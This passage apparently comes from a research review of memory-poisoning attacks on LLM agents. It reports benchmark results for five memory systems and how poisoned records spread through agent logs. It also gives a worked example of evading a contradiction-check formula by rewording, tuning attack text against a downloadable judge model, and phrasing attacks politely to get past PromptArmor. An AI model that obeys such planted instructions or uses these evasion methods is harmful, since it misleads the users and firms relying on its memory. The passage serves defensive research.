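A single false record can do more harm than a test with one later question would show. *MemoryDojo*, from researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, tracks the effects through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The attacker intervenes only once, adding one piece of text to one tool result, usually in the first task. The benchmark tests five memory systems without added defences.

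The table gives results for 93 sequences in which all the tasks were of the same kind, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. "Tuned" means that the attacker first improved the text by practising against the same type of memory system:

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Sequences affected at least once, original text | Sequences affected at least once, tuned text |
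|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 21.0% | 44.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Graphiti's low rates show that the form in which a system returns memories can act as a defence. It stored the tuned text in every sequence, but its searches returned short facts about how things are related, which often omitted the attacker's instruction. By contrast, Letta, like HERMES, keeps some memory in every prompt, so an instruction saved there can affect one task after another.

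The poison also multiplied, because an agent that obeyed the instruction might describe what it had done in the task's log, and the memory system could save that description as a new record. With the original text, 18% to 40% of the searches that returned poison included a later copy, depending on the system. With the tuned text, 37% to 63% did. The benchmark removes retrieved memories from each log before saving it, so the copies came mostly from what the agent said and did.

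Existing memories made the attack less effective, as they had for MINJA. When the researchers first loaded about 48 harmless conversations into memory and mixed the four kinds of task, the poison affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. The rate fell most with Letta, to 0%. With Memora, the agent still obeyed the attacker at least once in 45% of the sequences, because a small chance on each task adds up over a long sequence.

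### Attackers who adapt

A defence may stop every attack in a benchmark and still fail against someone who knows how it works. The contradiction check from Gao and colleagues is a simple example. It compares a candidate with each trusted record and rejects it if this score is above 0.58:

risk = 0.45 × shared words + 0.35 × changed addresses + 0.20 × update language

Each part runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a web page claims that Birch has "switched" to a new package server, and the claim scores 0.6 for words shared with the existing record and 1 for each of the other parts. The risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, so the check rejects it. If the attacker drops the word "switched" and rewords the claim until the first part is 0.4, the risk falls to 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.53, and the check accepts the same false address.

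An attacker can test wordings against a language model judge in advance, even though it has no formula to work around. Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as their judge, an open model that anyone can download, so an attacker could try hundreds of wordings on a private copy and publish only one that passed.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* reports that, with GPT-5.4-mini, the filter PromptArmor detected 85% of the attacks written as direct instructions but only 6% of those written as polite statements. The polite versions had not been tuned against PromptArmor, so a determined attacker might evade it even more often.

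*MemoryDojo* comes closest to testing an attacker who adapts. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the attacker's goal and a description of the memory system. It proposes a text, tries it on practice tasks, and gets feedback on whether the text failed because the system didn't save it, the search didn't return it or the agent ignored it. After several rounds, the attacker keeps the version that affects the most later tasks without causing too many ordinary tasks to fail. This tuning raised the share of affected later tasks by 1.6 percentage points for Graphiti and 31 for Letta. Texts tuned on one model often worked on others too. With Memora, they affected 48.7% of later tasks when GPT-5.4-mini was the agent, more than with the model used for tuning.

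The attacker in *MemoryDojo* adapted to the memory systems but not to a defence, because the benchmark includes none. The attacks in the MemPoison benchmark were fixed in advance. The AM-Sentry paper acknowledges that its attackers didn't know about the defence, and *The Price of Safety* has no attackers. So none of the four studies shows how well a defence holds against someone trying to get around it. A useful next test would be to add a gateway to *MemoryDojo* and tell the attacker whether it accepted each practice text.

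Some defences should be harder to defeat by trial and error. Rewording a web page doesn't change where it came from, so to get past a rule based on a reliable source label, an attacker would have to corrupt the label, which is harder. A gateway should also avoid giving the agent detailed reasons for a refusal, since an attacker who can see the agent's replies could use those details to improve the next attempt.

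### What the benchmarks leave out

These studies mainly cover one of a gateway's duties, keeping poison out of memory or stopping it from taking effect. None of them tests whether one project can read another's records. The mixed sequences in *MemoryDojo* come closest, because all four kinds of task share one memory. With Memora, a search returned the poison in 71% of later tasks of a different kind from the one the attacker targeted, though the agent followed it in only 3%. If those kinds of task had belonged to separate projects, a scope filter should have kept the poison out of the search results. GateMem and the tests of OGX measure leaks between users or tenants, but not in combination with poisoning.

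None of the four studies includes human review. This could make the defences look worse than they are, because a gateway might send a doubtful record to a maintainer instead of accepting or rejecting it. It also leaves out the time reviewers would spend on false alarms. If Birch and Alder produced 100 harmless candidates a day, a filter that flagged 15% of them would add 15 reviews a day, while one that flagged 0.4% would add about two a week.

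Recovery also gets little attention. When Gao and colleagues deleted the poisoned records and searched again, between 90.5% and 96.4% of the poisoned answers became correct. But the researchers already knew which records to delete, whereas a firm would first have to find them and any copies.

The tests are also short compared with real use. The largest store in the MemPoison benchmark held 500 records, and the longest sequence in *MemoryDojo* had 60 tasks. Birch's agents could exceed both figures within weeks. Over a year, many of the project's records would go out of date.
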